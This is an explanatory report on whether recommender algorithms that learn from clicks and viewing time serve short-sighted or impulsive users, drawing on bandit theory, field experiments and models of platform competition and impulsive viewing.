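# Do Algorithms That Learn from Engagement Serve Short-Sighted Users?

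## The learner, the user and what it means for them to be aligned

A recommender system is a program that chooses which video, song, article or product a person sees next. Such programs typically learn from behaviour, so a click, a few minutes of viewing or a thumbs-up changes what they show afterwards. Companies train chatbots on similar signals by asking people to rate or compare answers and adjusting the model towards the answers those people approve of. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) cites a 2015 study in which Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credited Netflix's recommender with 80 per cent of some 160 million hours of streaming.

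Whether learning from engagement serves a user depends both on how closely her recorded behaviour tracks what she wants and on whether she behaves differently because she knows that an algorithm learns from her. *Engagement* is the behaviour that the algorithm records and tries to increase, such as clicks, viewing time or approval ratings. *Welfare* is how well things go for the user by her own considered judgement, whether or not anyone observes it. The *learner* is the algorithm that repeatedly chooses an item, observes the response and adjusts its later choices. A learner is *aligned* with a user when the items it comes to show her are the ones that do most for her welfare.

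Alignment in this sense concerns results, and good aims don't guarantee it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses a platform that aims only at its users' welfare but can still make them worse off, because it observes only their engagement. An algorithm can also be aligned with some users without aiming at their welfare. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies an algorithm that optimises only for engagement and finds that some users can still get it to show them what they value.

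### The loop

In each round, the learner shows the user an item, and she clicks, watches, rates or skips it. The learner records her response, revises its estimate of her, and uses the new estimate to choose the next item. Haupt and colleagues divide the signals into explicit ones, such as likes, comments and shares, and implicit ones, such as which items a person chose to watch.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model the loop as a repeated game in which the user and the platform each receive a payoff every round. Their learner puts a weight on each candidate description of the user and revises the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose the only two candidates are a comedy fan, who clicks on eight comedies out of ten, and a person with little taste for comedy, who clicks on two out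 of ten. If the weights start equal, one click on a comedy raises the weight on "comedy fan" to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94.

Much of the disagreement about learning from engagement starts from the fact that the learner updates on a click without any information about why the user clicked. A click made out of boredom, or to train the feed, changes the weights exactly as much as a click made out of delight.

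### Bandits and regret

Computer scientists study the learner's side of the loop as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay out at different rates, and can find the good ones only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which the learner has a fixed set of items (the "arms") and T rounds. Each round it picks one item and collects a payoff, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The learner doesn't know each item's mean payoff at the start, and it never sees what the items it passed over would have earned.

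The learner therefore has to spend some rounds on *exploration*, choosing an item to learn about it even though another currently looks better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) dates the study of this trade-off to the 1930s. According to Slivkins, the original application was medical trials, where each round is a patient and exploration can mean giving someone the treatment that currently looks second best.

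*Regret* is the usual measure of how well a learner does. It equals T times the best item's mean payoff, minus the sum of the mean payoffs of the items shown:

$$R(T) = T\mu^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the mean payoff of the best item and $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean payoff of the item shown in round $t$. For example, suppose a news site has two headlines. Readers click on headline X 30 per cent of the time and on headline Y 20 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the site shows Y 150 times while it learns which is better. On average, always showing X would have produced 300 clicks and the site's choices produce 285, so its regret is 15 clicks.

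A *no-regret learner* accumulates some regret, but its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds increases. Fairly simple methods achieve this. One that Slivkins analyses shows each item a fixed number of times and then sticks with whichever did best. Its total regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. A better method alternates between items until one can be ruled out from the data, and its total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If the maximum reward per round is 1, the average regret over a million rounds is about 0.01 per round for the first method and 0.001 for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

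The payoff in the formula can be welfare instead of clicks, and this may change which item is best. Suppose the article under headline X usually disappoints, so that showing it is worth 0.10 to the average reader, while showing Y is worth 0.15. A learner that has settled on X adds nothing further to its *engagement regret*, but it adds 0.05 to its *welfare regret* every round. The learner can estimate its engagement regret from its own records, but estimating its welfare regret requires information about welfare that clicks alone may not supply.

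The basic model also assumes that an item's payoff depends on the item alone and comes from a distribution that stays fixed. In Slivkins' news example this is plausible, since a fresh reader arrives each round. A video feed deals with the same person again and again, and she may pass over something she likes because she doesn't want more of it next week. Her response then depends partly on what she expects the learner to do with it. (A stricter measure, *policy regret*, compares the learner's earnings with what a different course of action would have earned, counting the effect of that course on later payoffs.)

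### One listener and two items

Inferring users' welfare from their clicks requires an assumption, usually *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers through what they buy. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the models of users behind online platforms rely on it, mostly implicitly.

Shirali states the assumption more precisely, defining users as having *consistent preferences* when their engagement rises in proportion to their welfare. Chatbot training relies on the same condition, often through the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which turns choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer. If the condition holds, a learner that maximises the score also maximises what people want.

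The following example, adapted from one of Shirali's with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how the condition can fail. A woman puts on a music service while she works. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs draw her attention away from her work.

- Item a is the singer. It is tempting, holds her for 10 minutes, and is worth 0.8 to her.
- Item b is the calm music. It holds her for 5 minutes and is worth 1.

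The values 0.8 and 1 are for the whole spell of listening, not per minute. If the user skips an item, the service records no minutes and she gets nothing from it. The learner observes whether she engaged and for how long, but not the 0.8 or the 1.

In Shirali's model, the user chooses deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. She can therefore refuse item a but cannot decide to spend only five minutes on it. Her interests stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions. When she is relaxing in the evening, for example, she may find the singer both more gripping and more rewarding, so the learner has to infer from her behaviour which set of interests she has in that session. The learner starts each session with information about users in general, so other people's habits matter too.

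### Three meanings of "myopic"

Writers on this subject often call users myopic, or short-sighted, and mean at least three different things by it. A user may ignore that the algorithm learns from her. She may discount the future, giving later experiences less weight than present ones. Or she may act on impulse, against her own considered judgement.

A person can have any one of these traits without the others. A viewer might open a video app each night and like both celebrity gossip and woodworking lessons.

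Suppose first that the user doesn't know the app keeps track of her. She watches a gossip clip because she feels like one, stops when she meant to, and is glad she watched it. She cares about next month's evenings as much as tonight's. The app then shows her gossip for a week, and she thinks this is chance. She doesn't take the app's learning into account, but she is neither impatient nor impulsive.

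Now suppose she knows exactly how the app works and could predict the week of gossip. She watches the clip anyway, because what the app shows her next week matters little to her compared with tonight. She stands by the decision when asked about it over breakfast. She is short-sighted only in how much she discounts the future.

Or suppose that she understands the app, cares about next week as much as today, and skips most gossip clips to keep her feed in order. But when she does open one, she promises herself a single clip, then acts on impulse, watching it to the end and two more after it.

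Published papers don't use "myopic" and "naive" consistently for these cases. Haupt and colleagues call a user myopic when she disregards the effect of her choices on later recommendations, and Cen and colleagues call the same user "naive". Shirali uses "myopic" for a user who discounts the future. Kleinberg and colleagues use both words for the impulsive side of a divided person. Their "sophisticated" side foresees its own lapses, which is a different skill from foreseeing what an algorithm will infer. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applies "myopic" to the learner, meaning an algorithm that maximises only the quality of the next recommendation.

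The terms are clearest if *myopic user* means someone who responds to each item as if her response had no effect on later items, and *anticipating user* means someone who considers what the learner will infer from her responses. A separate number then measures discounting, and *impulsive choice* can mean behaviour that differs from what the same person wants on reflection.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

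A user with a discount factor γ, a number at least 0 and less than 1, values a payoff one step ahead at γ times its face value, a payoff two steps ahead at γ², and so on. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is her *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps she cares about, including the present one. A factor of 0.8 gives a horizon of 5 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. A user with a factor of 0 has a horizon of 1. She cares only about the item in front of her, so she is fully myopic in the discounting sense.

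Items beyond the horizon still count. At a factor of 0.8, an item five steps ahead carries about a third of the weight of the present one. Horizons from different models can't be compared directly, because a step can mean different things. In the music example a step is one item, so five steps take less than an hour of listening. In a worked example from Haupt and colleagues, the future counts twice as much as the present, which corresponds to a factor of two-thirds and a horizon of 3, but the "present" there is the entire trial period in which a platform learns about a new user.

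Discounting the future and ignoring the algorithm's learning are different traits, but they can produce the same behaviour. A user with a discount factor of 0 acts like a myopic user however well she understands the algorithm, since nothing it does later matters to her. Haupt and colleagues prove that when the discount factor is high enough, at least one user can do better than by simply consuming what she likes. They assume that the platform serves at least two kinds of content, that nobody is exactly indifferent between them, and that nobody likes everything or nothing of any one kind. Shirali studies a particular user's *critical horizon*, which is how far ahead she must look before steering the algorithm benefits her.

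Cen and colleagues leave discounting out of their model. Their anticipating user cares where the recommendations eventually settle, not how long they take to get there. If a platform waited a month before learning from new data, a user who discounts heavily would have little reason to adjust her behaviour, while their user would behave just as she would without the delay. They think their model is closer to how people reason about feeds.

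### Who commits first

In game theory, a *best response* is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other players do. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side (the leader) commits to a course of action first, and the other side sees it and best-responds. The leader can therefore choose with that response in mind.

In the models of Haupt and colleagues and of Cen and colleagues, the platform moves first by fixing a rule for turning behaviour into recommendations, and users who know the rule adapt to it. In Shirali's model, users move first through their standing habits, such as always skipping item a, and the algorithm, which has enough data to infer those habits, responds as well as it can. Neither order seems obviously right, since engineers do fix a ranking rule in advance, but the system then keeps adjusting to what people do. Having the platform move first suits the question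 of how a rule changes behaviour, while having users move first suits the question of what a person can obtain by changing her habits.

On the most favourable view, myopic users with consistent preferences give the learner sincere evidence, and it serves them well by maximising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues object that impulsive choices mislead the learner, so even a well-meaning platform can raise engagement while lowering welfare. Shirali argues that a user whose impulses and interests diverge may have to look well ahead, and accept a loss now, before an engagement-maximising algorithm will serve her. Cen and colleagues see a danger in foresight itself, because once people respond with the learner in mind, the data they produce under one algorithm no longer reliably predict how they would behave under another.

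## The case that learning from myopic users serves them

When a user never thinks about the algorithm, her choices reflect what she wants to watch. She might watch a woodworking lesson to the end and skip a celebrity clip that bores her. If the algorithm keeps adjusting to show her more of what she watches, then after a few thousand clips her feed should consist mostly of things she likes. She doesn't have to fill in a survey or manage her feed, and the company doesn't have to care about her, as long as it wants her viewing time and is competent at getting it.

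The argument relies on four conditions:

- **Sincere responses.** The user is myopic in the sense of ignoring what the learner will infer. An item's average engagement then depends on her and the item, and stays the same whichever algorithm is running.
- **Tracking.** Items that do more for her welfare get more engagement from her.
- **Stable preferences.** What the learner found out about her last month still holds this month.
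- **Exploration.** The learner tries enough items to be a no-regret learner in engagement.

If all four hold exactly, the learner ends up serving her. In practice, tracking will hold only roughly, so it matters how much welfare she can lose when the match is rough.

### From engagement regret to welfare regret

The following derivation is this report's own. Let $g_i$ be the average engagement that item $i$ gets from the user, say in minutes, and let $w_i$ be its average welfare. Suppose there is a positive number $c$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every item,

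$$|g_i - (c\,w_i + b)| \le e$$

Here $c$ is the number of extra minutes that go with one extra unit of welfare, and $e$ is the largest error this rate gives for any item.

Let $i^{*}$ be the item that is best for the user's welfare, and let $a_t$ be the item that the learner shows in round $t$. The welfare she loses in that round is $w_{i^*} - w_{a_t}$. Multiplying by $c$ and converting each welfare term into engagement introduces an error of at most $e$ each time, so

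$$c\,(w_{i^*} - w_{a_t}) \le (g_{i^*} + e) - (g_{a_t} - e) \le g_{\max} - g_{a_t} + 2e$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the engagement of the most engaging item. Adding up over $T$ rounds gives

$$c \times \text{welfare regret} \le \text{engagement regret} + 2eT$$

If $e$ is zero, welfare regret is at most engagement regret divided by $c$. A learner with no regret in engagement then has no regret in welfare either, even though it never observes welfare.

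Now suppose that each unit of welfare corresponds to 10 minutes of viewing and that the error is at most half a minute. If the learner has accumulated 300 minutes of engagement regret over 1,000 rounds, the user's welfare regret is at most (300 + 1,000)/10 = 130 units. Of these, 30 come from the learner's mistakes and 100 from the mismatch between minutes and welfare. With more rounds, the learner's mistakes shrink towards zero per round, but the allowance for the mismatch stays at 0.1 units per round.

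A loss close to that limit can happen. Suppose clip A is worth 0.50 to her and holds her for 5.5 minutes, half a minute longer than the exchange rate predicts. Clip B is worth 0.59 and holds her for 5.4 minutes, half a minute less than predicted. The learner finds that A is more engaging and settles on it, which gives her 0.09 less value than B would in every round. More data won't help, because its ranking of the clips by engagement is already correct.

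Errors that are the same for every item are harmless. If she lingers three minutes too long on everything, the constant $b$ accounts for the extra time and the ranking of items stays the same. Errors do damage when they differ between items, as in the earlier music example, with the singer at 10 minutes and 0.8 and the calm music at 5 minutes and 1. At 10 minutes per unit, no choice of $b$ gets the error below 3.5 minutes, so the guarantee only limits her loss to 0.7 per round. Her actual loss is 0.2, so the guarantee holds but is too loose to be useful to her.

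The exchange rate between minutes and welfare can also differ between people. This does no harm if the learner has enough data to treat each person separately. But if it picks one item for everybody based on total minutes watched, a person who watches 20 minutes per unit of welfare counts twice as much as one who watches 10.

### What field experiments have measured

Estimating $e$ requires a measure of each item's welfare that doesn't come from engagement, and large field experiments rarely have one. They can still show whether people do better with a learning algorithm than with a cruder ranking method.

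Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and others a uniform bestseller-based ranking. Personalisation increased two measures of engagement, searching and buying. To estimate the effect on welfare, the researchers fitted a model of how people search and calculated *consumer surplus*, roughly what shoppers gain from their purchases beyond what they pay. They also used the model to infer the retailer's goals. The retailer gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially.

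This is the most direct support for the optimistic view, because surplus is meant to measure welfare and the retailer wasn't simply trying to maximise it. But the researchers estimated surplus from what people searched for and bought, so they had to assume that those choices reflect what shoppers value. That assumption is close to the tracking condition. If shoppers bought things on impulse and regretted them, such a model would still record a gain.

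In *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (2024), Korganbekova and Zuber could follow buyers once they had the furniture at home. Their experiment at the retailer Wayfair, where Zuber worked, covered 9 million consumers from January 2020 to December 2021 and also compared personalised rankings with bestseller rankings. Among some 635,000 people shopping for dining chairs, personalisation had no detectable effect on clicks but raised the odds of a purchase by about 1.4 per cent, and both are forms of engagement.

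Two other outcomes, repeat purchases and returns, come closer to measuring welfare. People often buy one or two chairs, try them out, and come back for the rest of the set. Over periods of 30 to 500 days after a first purchase, the odds of a repeat purchase were 2.2 to 3.9 per cent higher with personalisation. Buyers were also about 10 per cent less likely to return a product, but only if the algorithm had picked it out for them. The evidence on returns is weaker than it looks, because shoppers chose which chairs to buy, and the personalised ones could include chairs they had already clicked on. A person who has looked at a chair twice may be less likely to return it, however the site ranked it.

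Even so, keeping a chair and buying four more like it is much better evidence of satisfaction than clicking on it. If the learner had been scored only on clicks, the two rankings would have received the same score.

The largest of these experiments by daily use comes from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Aridor, Chou and their colleagues all worked at Netflix during the project. The company froze the recommender for one group and gave the other group every update it released during that time, including new model designs and new weights on signals such as plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings.

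The group with the updates watched 0.37 per cent more hours, or about two extra minutes a week for someone who watches ten hours a week. They played something on 0.21 per cent more days and gave 0.57 per cent more positive thumbs ratings. They also watched at least half an hour of 1.3 per cent more titles, counting shorter titles if they finished them. These are all measures of engagement. Even a thumbs-up, which looks like a considered judgement, is one of the signals that Netflix trains its recommender to increase.

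The titles people played were, on average, no better matched to them. The share of plays that reached half an hour fell slightly, as did the share that received a positive thumb rating, while the shares that reached 15 and 45 minutes showed no detectable change. Aridor and colleagues think people were playing extra titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these lowered the average. When the researchers tried to correct for this, they couldn't tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches.

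Even in these researchers' model, more viewing doesn't necessarily make the viewer better off. A recommendation makes a title more appealing when she chooses but doesn't change what it is worth to her, so she may play a recommended title that is worth slightly less to her than playing nothing. She may still be better off if the added appeal represents time saved on searching, as the researchers interpret it, but she is worse off if it reflects only the title's prominence on the screen.

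All three experiments compare a learner with a bestseller list or with its own earlier version, whereas regret compares it with the best item. A service could easily beat a bestseller list and still give its users 0.1 units of welfare less than the best item would in every round. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) comes closer to the right comparison by estimating how rankings designed for revenue would compare with those designed for consumer welfare. The revenue rankings also raised welfare, by only a little less than the welfare rankings did. This is encouraging for online shops, though it is again a model's estimate, and a shop is a favourable case because customers have to pay for what they choose.

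### Whether users who can leave keep the platform honest

Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have good reason to serve shoppers well, because they want shoppers to come back. This is the usual reply to the worry that a company will maximise something other than its users' welfare. If users can leave, a company that treats them badly will lose them. In standard economic models, competition between two firms is enough to produce this effect. Unlike ordinary firms, though, learning platforms offer a service whose quality depends on how many users they already have.

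*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that each commit to a bandit algorithm to attract as many users as possible. Users then choose a platform and stay with it. The platforms observe the users' own payoffs, so the mismatch $e$ is zero by assumption, and any failure has to come from the market.

With one user, competition gives her the best available algorithm. If one platform offers her anything worse, the other can win her by offering the best.

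A platform with many users can make up for a bad algorithm with more data. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users are all on a platform with a poor algorithm, which is worth 65 to each of them. A rival platform has a good algorithm, which would be worth 90 to each user if everyone were there but only 60 to a user who is there alone. Nobody moves, because anyone who moved alone would drop from 65 to 60, although all of them would get 90 if they moved together.

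Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that users can end up with anything from the best an algorithm could give a lone user (60 here) to the best that pooled data could give them (90), but never less than 60. So users' threat of leaving sets a floor, though possibly a low one. A platform that enters the market early can stay near that floor, because a newcomer has to beat it with almost no data.

Policy reports have proposed sharing data between the platforms as a remedy. In the model, sharing removes the incumbent's advantage but creates a free-rider problem. Exploration is worse for the user who receives the uncertain item, while everyone benefits from what the platforms learn. Each user therefore prefers a platform that explores a little less and uses what other users' platforms learn. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' examples, which have one safe item and one risky one, every outcome in which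 both platforms use the same algorithm is worse than the best possible one.

They find that alignment returns in full in one case with many users, when those users are completely myopic in the sense that they give the future no weight. Such users care only about the first recommendation, which the platform makes before it has learned anything from anybody. The platform's size therefore doesn't matter, and competition gives users exactly what they care about. But this does little for someone who will still be using the service next year and would on reflection want next year's recommendations to be good.

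Competition can also discourage exploration, which the optimistic view relies on. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two platforms whose users arrive one at a time and each pick a platform for a single interaction. If every user picks the platform with the higher expected payoff, a platform's best strategy is a *greedy* algorithm, whatever its rival does. A greedy algorithm always shows what currently looks best and never explores on purpose. A platform that explores gives some users a worse result today, so it loses users to its rival, along with the data it was exploring to get. In simulations where users go by each platform's recent reputation, the exploring platform often loses nearly everyone in this way, though greedy algorithms don't always win.

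When competition is fierce, weakening it leads to better algorithms. If a small fraction of users choose a platform at random, an exploring platform always has someone to learn from. In the theoretical model, a platform with a sufficiently better algorithm wins all the other users after an initial learning phase, though a rival can still sometimes beat it by mixing some greedy choices into the same algorithm. In the simulations, users also did better when one platform had a head start than when both entered together. Aridor and colleagues conclude that learning is best when competition is neither very weak nor very fierce.

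Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the greedy result as a form of alignment, because a user who comes only once wants the best current guess. Aridor and colleagues measure the welfare of all users who arrive and find it low. Both findings can hold, because the thousandth user gets the platform's best guess, but that guess is poor when no earlier user took a worse-looking option to help improve it.

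### Leaving and coming back

Users who disengage usually open the app less often for a while and then return, rather than leaving for good. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models this with a single platform that seeks revenue. Each item earns some revenue and makes the user's experience better or worse, and these two effects can conflict. Her satisfaction is the sum of her experiences so far, and the higher it is, the more likely she is to use the app at the next step. If she is currently away, that probability is lower by an amount the researchers call *friction*.

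Consider a user whose likelihood of using the app rises in steps with her satisfaction, on a platform where more revenue always means a worse experience. The platform's best policy is either to take all the revenue it can while driving her satisfaction down indefinitely, or to bring her satisfaction to the edge of one of the steps and hold it there. It has no reason to make her happier than that step requires, so the threat that she will use the app less protects her only up to the last step.

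Calvano and colleagues find that users can get worse treatment when it is easy for them to come back. In their example, a user who dislikes the app stops using it, a moderately satisfied user continues with probability 60 per cent, and an enthusiastic user with probability 99 per cent. The platform discounts future revenue by a factor of 0.9 per step. Suppose a user starts out moderately satisfied, each ordinary visit earns the platform 1, and making her enthusiastic costs it a one-off 4 in revenue (a figure chosen for illustration).

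| What the platform does | Value if she returns easily | Value if any departure is final |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her moderately satisfied | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Pays 4 to make her enthusiastic | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Takes 5 at once and loses her | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the user returns easily, the platform leaves her moderately satisfied, because it loses little when she misses a visit. If any departure is final, the platform does better by making her enthusiastic. But this earns it only 0.2 more than exploiting her and letting her go, so if making her enthusiastic cost slightly more, the platform would exploit her instead.

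Calvano and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a platform will keep a user's satisfaction above a given level most of the time if she is worth enough to it. The more strongly her attendance responds to her satisfaction, the less she has to be worth. Disengagement therefore protects a user less if she earns the company little or opens the app out of habit, whatever it shows her. In the model, attendance follows satisfaction, but people who use an app on impulse may keep coming back to one they would rather quit.

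Users also have to recognise a better algorithm when they are offered one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this in an experiment that first measured people's attitudes to risk, then gave them choices ranked by a personalised algorithm. The measurements let him estimate how much each person stood to gain from an algorithm that optimised for her alone. People chose options with higher expected value when they had that algorithm, but for each additional dollar they stood to gain from it, they were willing to pay only about 15 cents more. Schleef takes this as a sign that they underestimated the benefit. If users of real platforms undervalue better algorithms to a similar degree, a company that improves its recommendations will attract fewer of them than it would if they recognised the full benefit.

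## The case that impulsive choices mislead even a well-meaning learner

The optimistic argument works only if users engage more with what makes them better off. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a kind of user for whom this isn't true, and work out what happens when a platform whose only goal is to make her happy learns from her behavior.

The argument starts with a guest at a party who sits near a bowl of potato chips and, before she knows it, has eaten nearly all of them. Her host means well and wonders whether to refill the bowl. She may want more chips, or she may hope the host will move the bowl away, and the nearly empty bowl looks the same either way. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, because she probably wouldn't have eaten salad on impulse.

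### Two systems in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive *system 1* and a reflective *system 2*. They borrow the labels from psychology without relying on the theory behind them. Economists have used similar models since at least 1981, when Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published one.

The user watches a stream of items. System 1 reacts to each item first. If the item appeals to it, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app, and both decisions take into account how often system 1 is likely to take over.

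Kleinberg and colleagues define welfare in their model as the utility of system 2, the reflective self, because they treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. The user foresees her own lapses but ignores what the platform will infer from them, so she is myopic and responds sincerely.

Four numbers describe her situation:

- The *value* $\bar v$ is what an average item is worth to system 2 while it still wants content.
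- The *span* $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- The *moreishness* $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and so carries her on to the next.
- The *outside option* $W$ is what she would gain by spending the time of one item on something else.

### Session length and utility

Her session has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 wants to stop. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item gives her a net gain of $\bar v - W$.

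She can't necessarily leave at that point. If the last item appealed to system 1, she watches another, and she keeps going until an item fails to appeal. This second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average. She gets nothing from these items and loses $W$ on each, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives her expected session length $T$ and expected utility $S$:

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

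$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, system 2 foresees a bad evening and she never opens the app, so both quantities are zero.

Without moreishness, the second term in both formulas is zero. If a platform then raises the span, the user stays longer and is better off, as revealed preference implies. With moreishness, a longer session doesn't necessarily mean she is better off, because moreishness lengthens the session but lowers her utility.

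Suppose the average item is worth 2, the outside option is worth 1 and the span is 0.9. System 2 then wants 10 items on average, however moreish the items are.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
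| 0.92 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 makes her sessions 40 per cent longer and her utility 40 per cent lower. This calculation counts an unwanted clip as worth nothing, even if she laughed at it. If impulsive fun does have some value, say 0.5 for each unwanted clip, she would still lose 2 of her original 10 units of utility.

### Long sessions of little value, then none

At a moreishness of 0.9, she watches 19 items in a long session but ends up barely better off than if she had never opened the app. Opening it still makes sense, because the 10 items she wants benefit her slightly more than the 9 unwanted ones harm her.

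The platform can't recognise her from her session length. If it had instead kept moreishness at 0 and raised the span to about 0.93, her sessions would also have grown from 10 items to 14, but her utility would have risen from 10 to 14 instead of falling to 6. Platforms usually judge such changes with an A/B test, in which they show two versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' behaviour, and both changes would pass with the same score.

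If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, her sessions lengthen until they reach 20 items, and then she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes. Sessions lengthen for as long as she uses the app, so they are longest when her utility reaches zero, and any further increase in moreishness makes her quit. The platform can therefore make a long run of successful changes and then suddenly lose her, with no earlier fall in session length as a warning. Kleinberg and colleagues link this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, and who are often among the heaviest users.

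How abruptly she quits depends on how the model represents boredom. In the basic version, system 2 is either fully interested or finished. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is nine-tenths, the first item is worth 3 and the outside option is still worth 1, she stops after 11 items when there is no moreishness. At a moreishness of 0.9, she wants to stop after 5 because she knows that staying risks a long run of unwanted clips, but she ends up watching 14 on average. In this version, session length rises overall as moreishness increases, but drops slightly each time she decides to stop earlier. A careful analyst might notice those drops before she quits.

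Quitting also depends on her foresight. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who choose partly from habit and partly by planning ahead. When the recommender was built to maximise engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly settled into compulsive use, while those who found most content non-addictive gradually left. Few users in either group reached a balance. Kleinberg and colleagues predict nearly the reverse, that the content hardest to stop consuming drives people away. In their model, system 2 always decides whether to open the app and accurately estimates whether the visit will be worthwhile, whereas habit can bring Livella and colleagues' users back regardless. Both results come from models, so they don't settle which users are more common, but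 a user governed by habit can't rely on quitting to protect her when her utility hits zero.

### Content manifolds

Engineers can't adjust moreishness directly, but they can change features such as the topics, length or pace of videos. Each combination of features produces some level of moreishness, span and value, which the platform doesn't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations it can reach a *content manifold*. Whether raising engagement helps the user depends on the shape of this set and the direction in which the platform moves along it.

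Moreishness often comes with things system 2 likes, since a funnier clip may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. Suppose that raising moreishness from 0 towards 1 also raises the value of an average item from 2 towards 3, with the span still at 0.9. As moreishness rises to about 0.68, the user's utility climbs from 10 to nearly 15 and her sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12. Beyond that point, sessions keep lengthening but utility falls, reaching zero at a moreishness of about 0.95, when sessions last nearly 30 items. An engagement-maximising platform keeps raising moreishness as far as it can. It would have served her very well if it had stopped at about 0.68, but it can't tell from her session length where to stop.

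Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging design is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or have a higher span and a lower value. If it is no more moreish, its longer sessions must come from a longer first phase, which means a higher span. But a longer first phase makes the user better off unless each item is worth less, so the design's value must be lower.

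Content with high span and low value can do harm even when the user never acts on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video might be worth 5 to her and send her away satisfied, for a net gain of 4. A muddled series might take her four videos at 1.5 each, for a net gain of 2. She acts on reflection throughout, so self-control would not help her. The learner still chooses the muddled series because it gets four times the engagement.

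Engagement is a good guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If moreishness never exceeds $\alpha$, and value always lies within $\beta$ of some level $v_0$, the user's loss from engagement maximisation is at most

$$2\beta\,E[T_{\text{best}}] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T_{\text{best}}$ is her session length under the design that is best for her. With moreishness of at most 0.1, values within 0.05 of 2 and a best session of 10 items, she loses at most about 1.2 out of roughly 10. If moreishness can reach 0.8, the limit rises to 9.2 and guarantees her almost nothing. Like the limit in the optimistic argument, this one depends on quantities that the learner can't read off from engagement.

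The layout of the screen matters as well as the content. When a site offers a choice of next videos, any of the thumbnails can catch the user's system 1. If each does so independently with probability 0.1, five suggestions catch her 41 per cent of the time. More options also help system 2 find something good, so the best number for her balances the two effects, and the number that maximises engagement tends to be too high. But a user who knows that a long menu is risky may become choosier and leave sooner. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which two options give her more utility than one, even though she watches less.

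### Why good intentions don't prevent it

These calculations leave out advertising and profit. The platform observes $T$, cares about $S$, and maximises $T$ because it believes that people do what they want. A company that cared only about viewing time would make the same choices. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the point to outsiders, such as a developer with no stake in a user's viewing time who writes a browser plug-in that re-ranks her feed according to her past activity. Without further information, the plug-in also has to favour whatever she engages with most.

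Better learning makes this problem worse. A poor learner might never find the most moreish content, but a no-regret learner will find it if it gets the most engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a restaurant. A restaurant also tempts its customers, but it knows the nutritional content of its food and changes its menu slowly. A platform searches a huge and growing stock of content, with little or no information about what any of it does for people.

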